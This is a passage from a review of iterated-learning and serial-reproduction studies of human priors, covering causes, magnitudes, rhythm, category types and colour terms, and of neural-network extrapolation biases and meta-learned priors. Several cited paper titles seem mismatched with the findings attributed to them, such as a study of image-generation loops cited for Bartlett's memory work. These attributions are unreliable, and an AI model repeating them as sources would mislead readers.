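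People in the chains expected a strong protein whatever the background. Under an earlier theory, that people expect a single strong cause, they would have expected a weak protein when the background was strong. To compare the priors, Yeung and Griffiths collected 19,439 judgments from another 432 people, covering a wide and even range of possible results. Predictions from the chains' prior differed from the average judgments by 13.5 points out of 100, compared with 16.7 for a uniform prior and 21.6 for the earlier theory.

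They then ran chains with four other stories, about machines that detect a special kind of pencil lead, the side effects of allergy medicines, music that makes dogs wag their tails, and psychics who make molecules emit light. People expected a strong cause in every case, most of all for the machines. Their expectations were less deterministic for medicines, and even less so for dogs and psychics. Surprisingly, the prior from the dog story predicted the judgments about genes better (10.6 points) than the prior from the gene story did.

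This suggests that people bring the same general expectation to all five stories, but its source is less clear. An experimenter who asks about a protein may imply that it is worth asking about. All five stories share this framing, so a strong prior for the named cause could reflect the framing as well as a general belief about causes.

### Reproducing things from memory

In *serial reproduction*, the learner only has to remember the material, not find a rule. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in his 1932 book *Remembering*. One person reproduced a story or picture from memory, and the next person worked from that reproduction. Bartlett concluded that the material drifts towards what people expect. According to *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, the changes he described were simplification, emphasis on particular details and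 assimilation to what people already know.

Stories are too complicated for anyone to say exactly what prior they should drift towards. In 2010 Jing Xu and Griffiths analysed serial reproduction as a form of iterated learning and tested it with magnitudes that vary along one dimension. Suppose, for example, that people expect lines to be about 10 cm long, with a variance of 1, and remember a line's length with an error that also has a variance of 1. By Bayes' rule, their best estimate is halfway between the remembered length and 10 cm. If the first person sees a 14 cm line, that person's reproduction will average 12 cm, the second person's 11, the third's 10.5 and the fifth's about 10.1.

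The average length returns to the prior mean, but the spread depends on how people respond. The reproductions end up with the prior's variance of 1 if people sample a length from the posterior, but only a third of that if they always draw their best estimate. Drawing errors also matter, because the next person sees the line as drawn, not as intended.

| How people respond | Final average (cm) | Final variance |
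|---|---|---|
| Sample from the posterior | 10 | 1.00 |
| Always draw the best estimate | 10 | 0.33 |
| Sample, with a shaky hand (variance 0.5) | 10 | 1.67 |
| Sample, but draw every line 0.5 cm too long | 11 | 1.00 |

In the last row, a constant error of half a centimetre has grown to a full centimetre, because each person adds the same error and corrects only half of the deviation passed on to them. Better memory makes this worse. If the variance of the memory error were 0.25 instead of 1, people would correct only a fifth of the deviation at each step, and the chain would end up 2.5 cm too high. When people have good memories, the result of a chain can therefore reflect the constant error in their responses more than their expectations.

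A further difficulty is that what looks like a prior in visual memory may have another cause. In *Serial reproduction reveals the geometry of visuospatial representations*, Langlois, Jacoby and colleagues (2021) ran 85 online experiments in which 9,202 people had to remember the position of a point in an image. Over a chain, the points gathered in particular places, which gave a detailed map of what looks like a prior over positions. The traditional explanation is that people expect things to be in those places. Langlois and colleagues instead propose that people devote more of their limited perceptual resources to some parts of an image and so remember positions there more precisely.

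Differences in memory precision alone can make points gather in one place. For example, people might remember a point near a corner correctly 90% of the time and otherwise place it in the open area, but remember a point in the open area correctly only 70% of the time and otherwise place it near the corner. If they report what they remember, 75% of the points end up near the corner, even though nobody expected them there. Samplers who had no preference for either place and knew how unreliable their memory was in each would correct for the difference, and 50% of the points would end up near the corner.

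*Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* makes the same distinction about the function chains. Increasing lines could survive because they are easier to encode, or because people guess them when memory fails. The paper urges researchers to separate the two effects. They predict different behaviour, because a guessing bias should appear whenever people lack information, but an encoding bias only when they have to remember something.

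### One human prior or many

The most extensive comparisons of people from different cultures use serial reproduction of rhythm. In *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music*, listeners hear a repeating two-second cycle of three clicks separated by random intervals. They tap along, and their own taps become the next rhythm they hear. After five rounds, the experimenters record the final rhythm and start again with a new random one. The distribution of final rhythms across many starts estimates the prior.

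A cycle might begin with intervals of 0.46, 0.58 and 0.96 seconds and end close to 0.5, 0.5 and 1, a ratio of 1:1:2. Nori Jacoby and Josh McDermott used this method in 2017 with listeners in the United States and members of the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. According to *Why Do Durations in Musical Rhythms Conform to Small Integer Ratios?*, random patterns turned into rhythms with small whole-number ratios in Jacoby and McDermott's study and in similar drumming experiments. The American and Tsimane' priors both peaked at such ratios, but not at the same ones.

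The later study extended the comparison to 15 countries. Every group favoured some rhythms with small whole-number ratios, but the importance of particular ratios varied between groups, often in line with local music. People therefore share a general form of prior for rhythm and differ in its details, much as Yeung and Griffiths found for causes across different stories. Researchers who tested only American students would have found the common form but mistaken some local details for universal ones.

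The common form of these priors need not come from a built-in preference for whole numbers. *Why Do Durations in Musical Rhythms Conform to Small Integer Ratios?* explores whether it could follow from established facts about how people perceive durations, none of which involve such ratios. The mechanics of tapping alone are also unlikely to explain it, because Jacoby and McDermott found consistent priors when people reproduced the rhythms in different ways, and these priors predicted which rhythms people could tell apart by ear.

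Individuals within a culture differ too. In *Cortico-striatal network architecture shapes rhythmic biases in music*, people reproduced random sequences of sounds just once. They generally made the intervals more equal, moved them towards ratios of 2:1 and 3:1, and used fewer distinct durations, but some did so more strongly than others. *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* likewise found that a person's errors were more similar to each other than to other people's.

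These differences affect the choice between chains within one person and chains across people. Yeung and Griffiths report that the two designs gave equivalent results in earlier work on concepts and memory, including that of Xu and Griffiths. In theory, though, the results can differ. Navarro and colleagues showed that learners with strong biases have a disproportionate influence on a chain across people, so the function and name chains may overrepresent the students with the strongest biases. If each chain stays within one person, as in the studies of everyday quantities, causes and rhythm, pooling the results gives the average of the individual priors. But two peaks in the pooled result could mean that everybody has both peaks or that two groups have one each, and researchers can distinguish these cases only by examining the chains separately.

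Chains within one person can violate the theory's requirement that each answer depend only on the latest data, because people may remember their earlier answers. Yeung and Griffiths tried to prevent this in their later chains by reminding people three times that every trial involved a new kind of cause and a new kind of effect.

Languages offer another way to test whether a bias is widely shared. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* compares the colour terms that emerge in laboratory chains with those of the world's languages. If chains of people from one place produce the colour-term systems that many unconnected societies use, a shared bias would plausibly explain both.

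### How chains compare with direct tests

Function chains produce increasing lines most often, with decreasing lines a distant second. Direct tests show the same order, both in how people learn the lines and in how probable they judge them. The model of Lucas and colleagues does not independently confirm this order, because its 8-to-1 weighting came from an iterated-learning experiment.

But the two methods measure the prior in different circumstances. In the arousal task, students learned part of a function thoroughly and then had to extrapolate. In the chains, the training bars came from the whole scale, so nobody had to extrapolate very far. The prior could influence the answers only because 50 trials were too few to learn most functions well. A chain therefore shows what people rely on when they have learned a function poorly, while an extrapolation test shows what they do where they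 have no data. These could differ, for example in someone who forgets details but accurately continues a curve they remember well.

The chains also give less precise evidence of which line people prefer. Kalish and colleagues measured progress by the correlation with y = x, which is perfect for any increasing straight line, whatever its slope or intercept. A student who just copied the length of the blue bar would have scored almost perfectly. The blue bar could be up to 30 cm long and the red one up to 25 cm, so matching their lengths would have produced y = 1.2x for most of the scale. Direct tests are more informative, and have found both a pull towards an intercept of zero and, when people rely on memory, a drift towards y = x.

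## How people generalize categories

Some sets of categories are small enough to list in full, unlike the possible functions relating two quantities. A researcher can then estimate how probable people find each kind of category and compare these estimates with how hard each kind is for people to learn.

In 1961 the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied categories made from eight objects, each large or small, black or white, and square or triangular. There are 70 ways to choose four of the objects as the members of a category. Many of these categories differ only in which feature plays which role. For example, "all the squares" and "all the white ones" both depend on a single feature. If we count such categories as the same, six types remain.

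A Type I category depends on one feature. A Type II category depends on two, and knowing only one of them doesn't help. For example, if the members are the black squares and the white triangles, we need to know both an object's color and its shape to tell whether it belongs, but not its size. A Type VI category depends equally on all three features. Any two members share exactly one feature, and knowing only two features of an object isn't enough to tell whether it belongs. Types III, IV and V each follow a one-feature rule with an exception.

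Shepard and his colleagues tested only six people, so Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994) repeated the study with 120 students in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning*. Each student learned two categories, which gave 40 learners for each type. On each trial, a student classified one shape and then saw the right answer. Students stopped after four consecutive eight-trial rounds without an error, or after 400 trials. The table shows the average error rate over all 400 trials, counting students who finished early as making no errors on the remaining trials.

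| Type | Example of a category | Categories of this type | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | All the squares | 6 | 1.0% |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | 6 | 3.2% |
| III | The squares, but with the small white triangle instead of the large white square | 24 | 6.1% |
| IV | The squares, but with the large black triangle instead of the small white square | 8 | 6.5% |
| V | The squares, but with the small white triangle instead of the small white square | 24 | 7.5% |
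| VI | Large black square, small white square, small black triangle, large white triangle | 2 | 14.3% |

The differences among Types III, IV and V were not reliable, but the other steps in the order were reliable and matched the 1961 results.

The students made about half as many errors on Type II as on Type IV. If people simply remembered examples and gave similar objects the same answer, they should find Type II harder. Each object has three neighbours that differ from it in one feature, and only one of them shares its category in Type II, compared with an average of 1.5 in Type IV. Shepard and his colleagues suggested that people learn to ignore the irrelevant feature. Nosofsky and colleagues later compared four models, and the best fit came from a network that learns how much attention to give each feature.

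### Completing a category from two examples

As with functions, people may learn a category slowly only because it is hard to remember. Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006), in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, removed the need for memory. They showed 117 people drawings of amoebae whose nuclei varied in shape, colour and size. On each trial, the person saw two members of a species and all 15 four-amoeba categories that included both, then picked one of those categories. The computer randomly drew two members of the chosen category as the examples for the next trial in that chain.

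Each person completed 120 trials. Sixty of the trials formed six chains of ten answers, with one chain starting from each type of category. The other 60 were mixed in among these, and their examples came from a randomly chosen category instead of the person's last answer. In a second experiment, 73 people saw three examples on each trial and chose among the five categories that fitted them.

Griffiths and colleagues then looked for the prior that made people's choices most probable, assuming that categories of the same type have equal prior probability. The table compares the result with the shares that random choices would produce.

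| Type | Random choice | Prior, two examples | Prior, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 8.6% | 68.7% | 65.1% |
| II | 8.6% | 13.6% | 19.5% |
| III | 34.3% | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| IV | 11.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| V | 34.3% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| VI | 2.9% | 3.9% | 4.4% |

To see how this prior leads to an answer, suppose the two examples in a trial are the small black square and the large white square. Every category has four members, so these examples are equally likely under any category that contains them both. The posterior is therefore the prior, rescaled to add up to one over the 15 categories that fit. The 68.7% for Type I is divided equally among six categories, so each has a prior probability of 11.45%. The same division gives the prior for each category of the other types.

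| Type | Prior per category | Categories that fit | Prior × number | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.45% | 1 | 11.45% | 61% |
| II | 2.27% | 1 | 2.27% | 12% |
| III | 0.20% | 4 | 0.80% | 4% |
| IV | 0.15% | 2 | 0.30% | 2% |
| V | 0.33% | 6 | 1.98% | 11% |
| VI | 1.95% | 1 | 1.95% | 10% |

The only Type I category that fits is "all the squares", so a sampler picks it 61% of the time. If the person picks it, the computer draws two of the four squares for the next trial. These might be the large and small black squares, which fit "all the black ones" just as well as "all the squares". Each category then has a posterior probability of 41%, so the chain can easily move from one to the other.

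The same arithmetic predicts that the chains should settle quickly. Any two members of a Type VI category share exactly one feature, as in the example above, so even a chain that starts from Type VI should produce a Type I answer 61% of the time on its first trial, close to the 69% in the prior. In the experiment, the proportions barely changed after the second or third answer, and they ended close to the estimated prior whichever type a chain started from.

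With three examples, the chains should move more slowly and by a different route. If someone sees three members of a Type VI category, no Type I category fits, so Type I can appear only later in the chain. Under the prior from the second experiment, the person should complete the Type VI category 72% of the time, choose a Type V category 25% of the time and choose Type IV otherwise. In the chains that started from Type VI, Type V became more common before Type I took over, as predicted. These chains had not fully settled after ten answers.

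Griffiths and colleagues estimated the prior from the same choices, so the overall proportions should agree with it. The order of events in the chains is better evidence because they did not adjust the model to fit it. Two and three examples also gave similar priors, as they should if people are samplers. Maximizers would have chosen a Type I category whenever one fitted. Random errors by maximizers can't explain the other answers, because random choices produce Types III and V each four times as often as Type II, and people favoured Type II over both.

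In the first experiment, Griffiths and colleagues excluded 48 of the 117 participants because they judged that these people were probably answering at random. Someone who considered all 70 categories equally probable would also answer at random, so the exclusion would remove people who had no preference along with people who weren't paying attention. The second experiment is less open to this objection, since it excluded only 9 of 73.

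The estimated prior mostly agrees with the order of difficulty, except for Type VI. People learn Type VI most slowly, but the prior gives each Type VI category about six times the probability of a Type V category and almost the same probability as a Type II category. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that this is because people could see all four members at once, and so may have noticed and liked Type VI's strong symmetry. Students in the learning experiments saw one object at a time and had to remember the rest. If this explanation is right, learning difficulty and chains measure somewhat different things, especially for categories that are regular but hard to remember.

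### Chains within one person and across people

Each of these chains ran within a single person. Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2008), in *Using category structures to test iterated learning*, also ran chains across people. Caldwell, Atkinson and colleagues (2019), in *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture*, report that Griffiths and colleagues found no systematic difference between the two designs.

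A later study, Ferdinand and Perfors's *The evolution of category systems within and between learners* (2020), did find a difference. People learned which of two invented names went with each of ten seashells, which ranged from dark to light grey. The chains began with randomly assigned names. Each learner had 30 training trials and then named all ten shells. Those answers became the training data for either the next person or the same person again.

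There are 1,024 ways to give two names to ten shells, and only 18 of them split the shells into a darker group and a lighter group. Chains across people mostly ended with such a split, while chains within one person ended with more varied and complicated systems. Chains within people also passed through 19% of the possible systems, compared with 9% for chains across people. Part of that gap arises because there were 90 chains within people and only 45 across them, but chains within people were also more diverse on a measure that corrects for the number of chains. A second experiment with shells from blue to purple gave similar results, although the difference in diversity was less certain.

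Ferdinand and Perfors think this happens because people have different priors. A complicated system survives in a chain across people only if each of them can learn it, so these chains end up with simple systems that everyone finds natural. Memory might also contribute, because people in the individual chains saw the same shells and names in every round and could have remembered an odd system from the round before. The amoeba task had nothing to memorize, which may be why the two designs gave similar results there. The shell chains also stopped as soon as two successive sets of answers were identical. This rule favours systems that are easy to copy exactly, so the end points are not a fair sample from a stationary distribution.

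### Categories on continuous scales

Two long-standing theories of categorization are hard to distinguish when objects have only three two-valued features. *Prototype models* assume that people compare a new object with a single typical member, so they favour compact categories. *Exemplar models* assume that people compare it with every member they remember, so a category can consist of several separate clusters. In *Nonparametric Hierarchical Bayesian Models of Categorization*, Canini (2011) reports a large joint experiment with Griffiths, Wolf Vanpaemel and Kalish in which participants could show a preference for either kind of category. The four also described this work in a 2014 journal article.

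The study used four sets of 64 images. One set showed circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line drawn from the centre, one showed rectangles of different widths and heights, and two showed irregular blobs. Each person learned the categories of 32 images and then sorted all 64 into two categories without feedback. The 1,440 participants formed 96 chains of 15 people. Some chains started from categories with a straight boundary and others from more complicated categories.

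Canini measured complexity with a statistical model that works out how many clusters a category needs. A pure prototype category needs one.

| Images | Typical categories late in the chains | Clusters per category |
|---|---|---|
| Circles | Large and small, or split by the angle of the line | 1.6 |
| Rectangles | Tall and wide, or nearly square and elongated | 2.6 |
| Blobs, first set | Neighbouring sections of a ring of similar shapes | 3.4 |
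| Blobs, second set | No clear pattern | 4.9 |

For each set of images, the categories ended up similarly complex whatever the chains started with. For circles and rectangles, the categories became simpler. Canini concludes that neither theory fits every kind of image, because people prefer a few simple categories for some images and a wider range of complicated ones for others.

The conclusion is stronger for the circles than for the blobs. Haphazard answers also take many clusters to describe, so a high count can mean that people had hardly any preference. Canini suggests that people's biases about the second set of blobs may be very weak, or that people noticed features his plots did not capture. He also replaced 445 people who had put more than twice as many images into one category as into the other. The chains therefore show which categories people prefer when the two must be roughly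 similar in size, just as the amoeba chains show which ones they prefer when each must have exactly four members.

### Who chooses the features

Researchers can list the 70 categories only because they chose the three features first. A category that looks complicated on the list may be simple to people who see the objects in terms of other features. For example, the experimenters varied the width and height of Canini's rectangles, but other people who arranged them by similarity put them roughly along a curve from tall and narrow to short and wide. In terms of width and height, the category "wider than tall" has a diagonal boundary that depends on both measurements, but it depends on only one feature for someone who sees proportions.

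The order of difficulty also changes with the features. *REFRESH* (Sanborn, Heller and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which people find Type II easier than Type IV only with *separable* features, which are easy to attend to one at a time, such as size and colour. The advantage disappears with *integral* features, such as the hue and saturation of a colour. Even with separable features, one experiment that varied shape, size and colour found Type II reliably easier only when size and colour mattered and shape did not. This is a problem for the amoeba prior, which gives all six Type II categories the same probability whichever two features they use.

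Children learn and sort categories differently from adults. Three-year-olds learn Type IV as well as adults do but struggle with Type I, and even eight-year-olds are worse than adults at Type II. When children sort objects freely, they tend to group them by overall similarity, while adults nearly always group them by a shared feature. Sanborn and colleagues argue that people learn the adult preference from natural categories. Bowls, for example, come in many colours but vary less in shape, so a learner who meets many such categories could come to expect members to match on one feature and differ on others. A model that starts with no special features and learns about natural categories acquires the adult biases. This shows that experience could be enough to produce the preference, but not that children acquire it that way.

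There is less direct evidence about natural stimuli, because most studies of them teach people categories that already exist. For example, Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel taught novices to sort pictures of rocks into the categories geologists use (*Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning*). That tests how people generalize from examples of a category, but not which categories they would have expected before the training.

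The study of colour terms mentioned earlier, *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, is an exception. People learned between two and six invented colour words from a few examples and then used them to label 330 colours. The experimenters ran 30 chains of 13 people and compared the results with a survey of 110 languages from non-industrial societies. The chains that began with random labels quickly became more like those languages. From the fourth person onwards, their colour systems were not detectably further from the surveyed languages than those languages typically are from one another.

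Any tidy division of the colours would look more like a real language than random labels do, so the experimenters also tested versions of the final systems shifted along the scale of hues. These versions were just as tidy but matched the languages less well, so the chains had also put the boundaries in roughly the right places. All the participants spoke English, which may have influenced where they put the boundaries. But they had not simply recreated English, because their systems differed from English speakers' use of six basic English colour words much more than English speakers differ from one another.

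## Neural networks trained on the same kinds of task

A researcher can also give the arousal task to a neural network by training it on amounts between 30 and 70 and then recording its output at 100. If the network started from random weights and has learned nothing else, that output depends on its training-time bias. In simple networks, much of this bias comes from a single component.

A network with one input, x, and one hidden layer computes

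f(x) = c + Σᵢ vᵢ g(wᵢx + bᵢ)

Each hidden unit i multiplies the input by a weight wᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ, and applies an *activation function*, g, to the result. The network's output is the sum of the units' outputs, each multiplied by a weight vᵢ, plus a constant c. Training adjusts the weights and constants but not g.

One common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, g(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU unit gives zero on one side of the point x = −bᵢ/wᵢ and a sloping line on the other, so the network's graph consists of straight pieces with a bend for each unit. To the right of the last bend, the units with a positive wᵢ are on and the others are off, so the output is exactly a straight line whose slope is the sum of vᵢwᵢ over the units that are on. The output is also a straight line to the left of the first bend, where the units with a negative wᵢ are on instead.

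Another activation function, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Far from the data, every tanh unit is close to one of these two values, so the network's output is almost constant.

For example, take a network with two units, f(x) = g(x) − 2g(x − 1), where g is the activation function. With ReLU, the output beyond x = 1 is 2 − x, which gives −8 at an input of 10 and −98 at 100. With tanh and the same weights, the output is almost exactly −1 at both inputs. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that for networks of this kind with any number of layers, ReLU networks approach a straight line and tanh networks approach a constant as the input grows in any direction.

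A ReLU network becomes linear beyond its last bend, but that bend could lie far outside the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020, *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*) trained ReLU networks on various nonlinear functions and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation, so the networks had straightened out almost immediately. Xu and colleagues also proved that, for a very wide network with one hidden layer trained in very small steps, the slope approaches its final value at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin.

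These networks therefore extrapolated linear functions well but failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots. With several inputs, they extrapolated even a linear function well only if the training examples covered every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger if one input never varied or some inputs were always positive.

### The same line for different reasons

People also tend to extrapolate curves in straight lines, and their predictions are sometimes close to what a ReLU network would produce. Suppose a ReLU network has learned the quadratic from the arousal task perfectly for amounts between 30 and 70, and extrapolates in a straight line from each edge, using the curve's slope there. At 70, the curve's height is 176.7 and its slope is −3.33, so at 99 the network would predict 176.7 − 3.33 × 29, or about 80. The true value is 10, and the students who extrapolated at both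 ends averaged 81. At 1, the network would again predict about 80, while the students averaged 63.

The same kind of network would not match people on the line y = 2.2x + 30. It would continue the line correctly, giving 248 at an amount of 99 and 32 at an amount of 1, but students answered too low at both ends. People's answers tend to drift towards a line with a slope of one and an intercept of zero. The ReLU function does not produce this tendency, and neither did the early network model ALM until Busemeyer and colleagues built it into the model's starting weights.

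Networks and people can both extrapolate in a straight line for different reasons, which researchers can tell apart by changing the conditions. If they replace ReLU with tanh and keep the same training data, the network's extrapolation levels off, so its straight line came from the activation function. When people have to rely on memory, their answers move towards y = x, so their straight line comes at least partly from what they expect. A network that matches people on one curve may therefore differ from them on another.

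### Functions that repeat

People can continue repeating patterns, as some did with the sawtooth in the kernel study by Wilson and colleagues. ReLU and tanh networks cannot continue a repeating pattern indefinitely, because far from the training data a ReLU network's output becomes a straight line and a tanh network's becomes constant. When Ziyin and colleagues trained such networks on a sine wave, the networks fitted the training points but did not continue the wave.

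Ziyin and colleagues then used x + sin²(x), a function that rises steadily with a ripple, as the activation function. A network using it continued the wave at the right frequency but with a slightly wrong height. A plain sine also repeats, but networks that use it are hard to train because many different settings give the same output and training gets stuck among them.

A researcher can instead change the input. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a tanh network with five hidden layers on a sine wave between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. The average error was 156% of the wave's average size when the network received x as its input, but 0.3% when the same architecture received sin x and cos x. Both versions had an error of 0.3% inside the training range, so testing them there would not have revealed the difference. Because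 sin x and cos x take the same values again in every cycle, the new inputs turn extrapolation into interpolation and in effect build in the fact that the function repeats.

Transformers trained from scratch on such tasks have related difficulties. In *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) combined pairs of repeating sequences. For example, adding 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 to 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 gives 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5, which then repeats. The transformers learned the combinations in their training data but failed on new combinations of familiar periods and on periods outside the training range. More data and larger models helped with the new combinations, but only slightly with the new periods.

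### Rules, examples and irrelevant features

Networks trained from scratch also have biases about categories. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) adapted an experimental design from psychology to measure these biases. After one of three kinds of training, a learner must decide whether a green circle is a "dax" or a "fep".

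| Condition | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond is a dax, purple circle is a fep |
| Zero shot | Green diamond is a dax, purple diamond is a fep |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond is a dax, purple circle and purple diamond are feps |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the label equally well, so the answer shows which feature the learner picks up more readily. In the zero-shot condition, only colour can help, so almost any learner should answer "dax". In the partial-exposure condition, colour alone still explains every example. A learner that looks for the simplest rule should again answer "dax", but one that compares the green circle with remembered examples will find that it has the same shape as a fep. The drop in accuracy from zero shot to partial exposure therefore measures how much the learner relies on remembered examples.

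Dasgupta and colleagues first checked the measure on models whose behaviour they knew. A classifier restricted to straight boundaries showed no drop, while a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel showed a large drop that grew as the length scale shortened. The drop for small neural networks was between the two.

They then trained a network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. The test reviews all contained the word and all had the same sentiment. When no training review contained "film", the network classified 84% of the test reviews correctly. When half of the training reviews with the opposite sentiment contained it, accuracy fell to 30%. This is worse than guessing, so the network had evidently treated "film" as a sign of the opposite sentiment. Every training review with the word had that sentiment, so this rule fitted the training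 data as well as the intended one.

Image networks showed the same tendency. In one test, networks learned to recognize men in photographs of celebrities without seeing any blond men in training. They classified 60% of blond men correctly when the training photographs included blond women, and 75% when they did not.

Dasgupta and colleagues say that people typically follow the simple rule in the partial-exposure condition, but their experiments tested only machines. The strong preference for one-feature categories in the amoeba study supports their claim. However, most people in Herzog and Goldwater's function task relied on remembered examples, so the difference between people and networks may depend on the task.

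### Measuring training-time bias directly

Researchers have recently begun to measure how architecture affects larger networks trained on more natural data. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 transformers from scratch on ordinary text, computer code or mathematics questions. They replaced the standard activation functions with flexible curves, fitted these curves to one dataset and froze them. They then trained new networks with the frozen curves, starting from random weights, on the same dataset or another one. Only 128 numbers carried over from the fitting stage.

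Networks with curves fitted to a dataset almost always learned it better than standard transformers did. Networks with curves fitted to mathematics questions learned ordinary text and code worse than standard transformers, while those with curves fitted to ordinary text learned mathematics about as well as standard transformers. Curves fitted to scrambled text worked very poorly, so the successful curves reflected more than word frequencies.

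This is good evidence that a small change in architecture alters which data a network learns easily. But Teney and colleagues tested the networks on new samples of the same kinds of data, not on extrapolation. The networks were also small, with 40 million to 120 million weights.

The order in which a network learns is another clue to its bias, as it is with people. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) describes the well-established *spectral bias*, in which networks learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. Similarly, people find cyclic functions the hardest to learn.

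Other work is closer to inferring human priors from predictions. Many training methods add a *regularizer*, a penalty that counts against some solutions even if they fit the data. In Bayesian terms, the penalty acts like the negative logarithm of a prior. Training can also favour some solutions as if it had such a penalty, even when none was added. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) assumes a form for this implicit penalty and estimates its parameters. Earlier measures gave only the amount of bias, not which solutions it favours. One such measure is based on how unlikely a randomly drawn hypothesis is to generalize well.

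Researchers can also run chains of networks. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik in which each of 300 generations of small networks learned the meanings of quantity words from the previous generation. A meaning such as "more than three" is *monotone* because it remains true if the number grows, while "an even number of" is not. Single networks learned monotone meanings more easily, and the chains amplified this bias even when they started from random meanings. The proof about samplers does not cover networks trained in this way, so the final mixture of meanings shows the direction of their bias but not its strength.

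### Learning a prior from many tasks

All of these networks learned one task, or one kind of data, from scratch. In *meta-learning*, a network trains on thousands of small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. In each training task, the network sees some inputs with their outputs and predicts the output for the next input. Training adjusts the weights after each batch of tasks. After training, the network learns new tasks only from the examples it receives, so its expectations are an in-context prior.

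The practice tasks determine this prior. During training, the network assigns probabilities to possible outputs and receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. The average penalty is smallest when the network's probabilities match how often each output actually follows the examples seen so far:

p(y | x, examples) = Σ p(task | examples) p(y | x, task)

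The sum runs over all the tasks in the collection, and p(task | examples) comes from Bayes' rule, with each task's frequency in the collection as its prior. Suppose three quarters of the tasks compatible with the arousal training data continue as a line and one quarter repeat the nearest response. At an amount of 100, the ideal network assigns a probability of 0.75 to the answer 250 and 0.25 to the answer 184, so its average prediction is about 234. A real network only approximates this. If the examples are unlike those of any practice task, the argument no longer applies and the network's answer again depends on its training-time bias.

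The experiment by Aguilar and colleagues shows how a prior acquired in this way can override the data. They used a sine wave and a polynomial that differ by at most about 1% between −π and π but diverge widely beyond π. They trained their network on one function or the other. They also gave the same data to TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many time series, and TabPFN, a pretrained prediction model for tables, without changing either model's weights. The percentages compare each model's continuation with both functions.

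| Model | Data from | Error against the sine | Error against the polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | Sine | 156% | 101% |
| Network trained from scratch | Polynomial | 154% | 101% |
| TimesFM | Sine | 9% | 100% |
| TimesFM | Polynomial | 10% | 100% |
| TabPFN | Sine | 226% | 101% |
| TabPFN | Polynomial | 224% | 101% |

TimesFM continued the data as a sine wave even when the data came from the polynomial, presumably because repeating patterns are common in time series. A model that always answered zero would have an error of 100% against the polynomial. TabPFN did no better than the network trained from scratch, because it keeps its predictions within the range of the training outputs. The prior a model gets from broad pretraining therefore doesn't necessarily help it extrapolate.

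Varied training data also help a transformer handle new inputs. According to *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), Kawata and colleagues showed that a transformer trained on varied data learns to retrieve information by its content, while one trained on less varied data learns a shortcut based on position. The shortcut fails on new inputs, where retrieval by content still works.

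### Practice tasks written by a language model

To give a network a human-like prior, a researcher needs a collection of tasks like those people meet in everyday life. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish and colleagues used the language model Claude 2 to generate such a collection. They asked it for pairs of quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, and then for 20 pairs of values for each pair of quantities. This gave about 10,000 tasks, of which roughly 75% were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic. Most of the linear functions had a positive slope and an intercept near zero.

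They trained a small transformer on these tasks and called the result ecologically rational meta-learned inference, or ERMI. They did not fit the function-learning model to any human answers, but it reproduced five patterns known from experiments with people. It learned increasing lines better than decreasing ones, increasing lines faster than increasing curves, functions that keep one direction better than those that turn, and non-cyclic functions better than cyclic ones, and it interpolated better than it extrapolated. The differences were often large. For example, its average squared error was 44% lower for increasing lines than for decreasing ones. The evidence on curves is less clear, because the figures on learning speed compare increasing lines with decreasing lines, not with increasing curves.

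ERMI also reproduced a human error that a plain ReLU network would not make. Kwantes and Neal taught 14 people the line y = 2.2x + 30 and asked them to type predictions. Like these people, ERMI underestimated y outside the training range, especially at small inputs. ERMI learned its prior from tasks in which lines tend to pass near zero.

Jagadish and colleagues then compared ERMI with a transformer trained on another 10,000 tasks, drawn from Lucas and colleagues' hand-made prior. They gave both models the scatter plots that 177 people had drawn functions through. In some plots the points filled the graph, while in others they took up only 40% of it, so people had to extrapolate. The errors below are average squared distances between the models' predictions and people's drawings, on a scale from −1 to 1.

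| Practice tasks | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model (ERMI) | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Drawn from the hand-made prior | 0.026 | 0.042 |

In the extrapolation condition, these errors correspond to typical distances of 0.15 and 0.21. Since both models used the same method and neither was fitted to human data, the difference must come mainly from the practice tasks. The choice of practice tasks can therefore give a model a prior closer to the human one.

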